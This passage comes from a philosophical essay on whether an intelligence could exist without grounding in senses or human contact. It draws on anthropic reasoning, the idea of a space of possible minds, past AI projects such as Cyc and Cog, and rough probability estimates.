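Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such situations, as Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those ten rooms if the coin landed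 heads, but had only a 1% chance of being in one if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people. This makes tails 100 times more likely than heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the evidence from your room number.

The same reasoning applies if we replace having a low room number with having a body. Suppose that if bodiless minds existed, they would outnumber minds with bodies by 99 to 1. On the self-sampling assumption, your having a body is strong evidence that there are none. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, it is no evidence. The answer depends too on whether a bodiless mind counts as an observer you might have been, which is doubtful if, like some of Chalmers's pure thinkers, it isn't conscious. Even strong evidence that no bodiless minds exist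 wouldn't show that they are impossible.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying the structure of "the space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space animals, any extraterrestrials, every AI that people might build, and minds that could have evolved but never did. A mind can therefore be possible even if it has never existed.

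Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a map of possible minds on which all human minds fit in a tiny circle, all earthly life fits in a slightly larger one, and the huge remaining area holds other possible minds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, calls animal intelligence "only a single point (or a little cloud)" in a large space. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that, because this space is so wide, a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim that at least one AI could have some property.

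The map is a useful reminder of how few kinds of mind we have seen, but Yudkowsky did not base it on a survey. Nobody knows how much of the area outside the circles contains working intelligences, or how many of those would lack contact with a world. The size of the space can't settle this, since even an infinite set can lack a given kind of member. For example, none of the infinitely many even numbers greater than 2 is prime.

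In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) offers a proof that there are infinitely many minds. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is *N*, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1, and repeats this forever. The proof works if a different favourite number is enough to make a different mind. But infinitely many minds need not vary much. If the original needed senses and company to become intelligent, every copy might need them too.

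Yampolskiy also treats every mind as software. He argues that anyone who thinks minds are physical must accept that a computer could simulate them accurately. Some philosophers would accept this and still deny that the simulation is a mind, though that matters little to what it can do. But Yampolskiy considers only minds that can interact with their environment and with other minds. That excludes a pure thinker, so his argument can't show that one is possible.

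Researchers also couldn't settle the matter by testing every program. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Researchers can still study particular programs, but they can't expect to identify every program that is a mind.

Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have sharp breaks, rather than to allow every combination of properties. He thought that different designs would suit different requirements, each with its own trade-offs. Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, also assumes trade-offs, so that a mind that is better in one respect will be worse in another. A car maker can choose any colour without affecting the engine, but can't double the car's weight without affecting how much fuel it uses. If grounding is like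 colour, an engineer could leave it out and keep the intelligence, but if it is like weight, leaving it out changes everything else. We can't tell which comparison is right from the idea of a space of minds, and both sides usually assume an answer.

### Searches that did look

A long run of failures is sometimes good evidence that something is impossible. Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining them. It was right, although physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. Many capable people had tried to build such a machine, so if it had been possible, someone would probably have succeeded.

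AI research was also a search of this sort, though unlike evolution it looked for minds that run on computers. From the 1950s on, many researchers tried to build general intelligence out of symbols and explicit rules, without senses and without training on large amounts of human writing. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering everyday facts and rules by hand. None of these programs became generally intelligent. If we assume a 50% chance that such a mind was within reach, and a 30% chance that the researchers would have built it if it was, their failure lowers the 50% to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%.

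The absence of past examples is evidence that intelligence requires grounding, but other explanations fit it too. Researchers who thought AI needed a body also failed. In 1993 Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to learn by interacting with people, and it didn't become generally intelligent. Computers then were too slow for most of the methods that work today, which would have held back both approaches. The failures mainly show what people couldn't build with the tools they had, and they show very little about whether intelligence without grounding is a contradiction.

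AlphaZero mastered three board games without human examples, but the systems that can do many kinds of tasks have all learned from huge amounts of human text. This is some evidence that learning from people is the easiest way to build a system with broad abilities, and perhaps the only practical way at present.

#### Patterns with a common cause

All known life depends on liquid water. This may be because it all descends from one ancestor that did, or because no other liquid works as well. Similarly, intelligent animals may all have bodies because they inherited them, or because intelligence is hard to develop without one. A sceptic can't simply assume that ancestry fully explains why intelligent animals all have bodies.

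To choose between these explanations, we need to know how the common feature contributes to intelligence. Brewer gives a reason to take absences seriously even before we know this. Many geologists think that blueschist, a type of rock, forms only where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, and nobody has found any more than about a billion years old. Some geologists infer that plates weren't moving in the modern way before then. Others reply that erosion destroyed the older blueschist, or that the Earth was then too hot for it to form. So much of the early rock record is missing that the absence is weak evidence by Sober's standard, but Brewer thinks geologists should still treat it as evidence, because that leads them to test these explanations.

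His advice applies here. The lack of intelligent animals without senses is a good reason to investigate what the senses contribute, which researchers can do by removing one kind of contact at a time from an artificial system. But a hypothesis doesn't deserve confidence just because it is worth investigating, and Brewer's argument gives no higher probability than Sober's does.

### Possible and likely

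An ungrounded intelligence may never exist, even if nothing rules it out. Evolution modifies existing animals, and companies mostly modify systems that already work, so new minds are not a random sample of possible designs. Most of the minds that anyone builds might therefore have had a great deal of contact with people, even if most possible minds had none.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a general AI could develop without learning anything from human beings. She might give a 20% chance that, if so, a laboratory will make a serious attempt in the next two decades, and a 10% chance that such an attempt would succeed. The chance that we will see such a system in that time is then

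0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018,

or just under 2%. The figures are invented, but there is a good reason to make the second one low. Developers already have a vast store of human writing, and to build this system they would have to throw it away.
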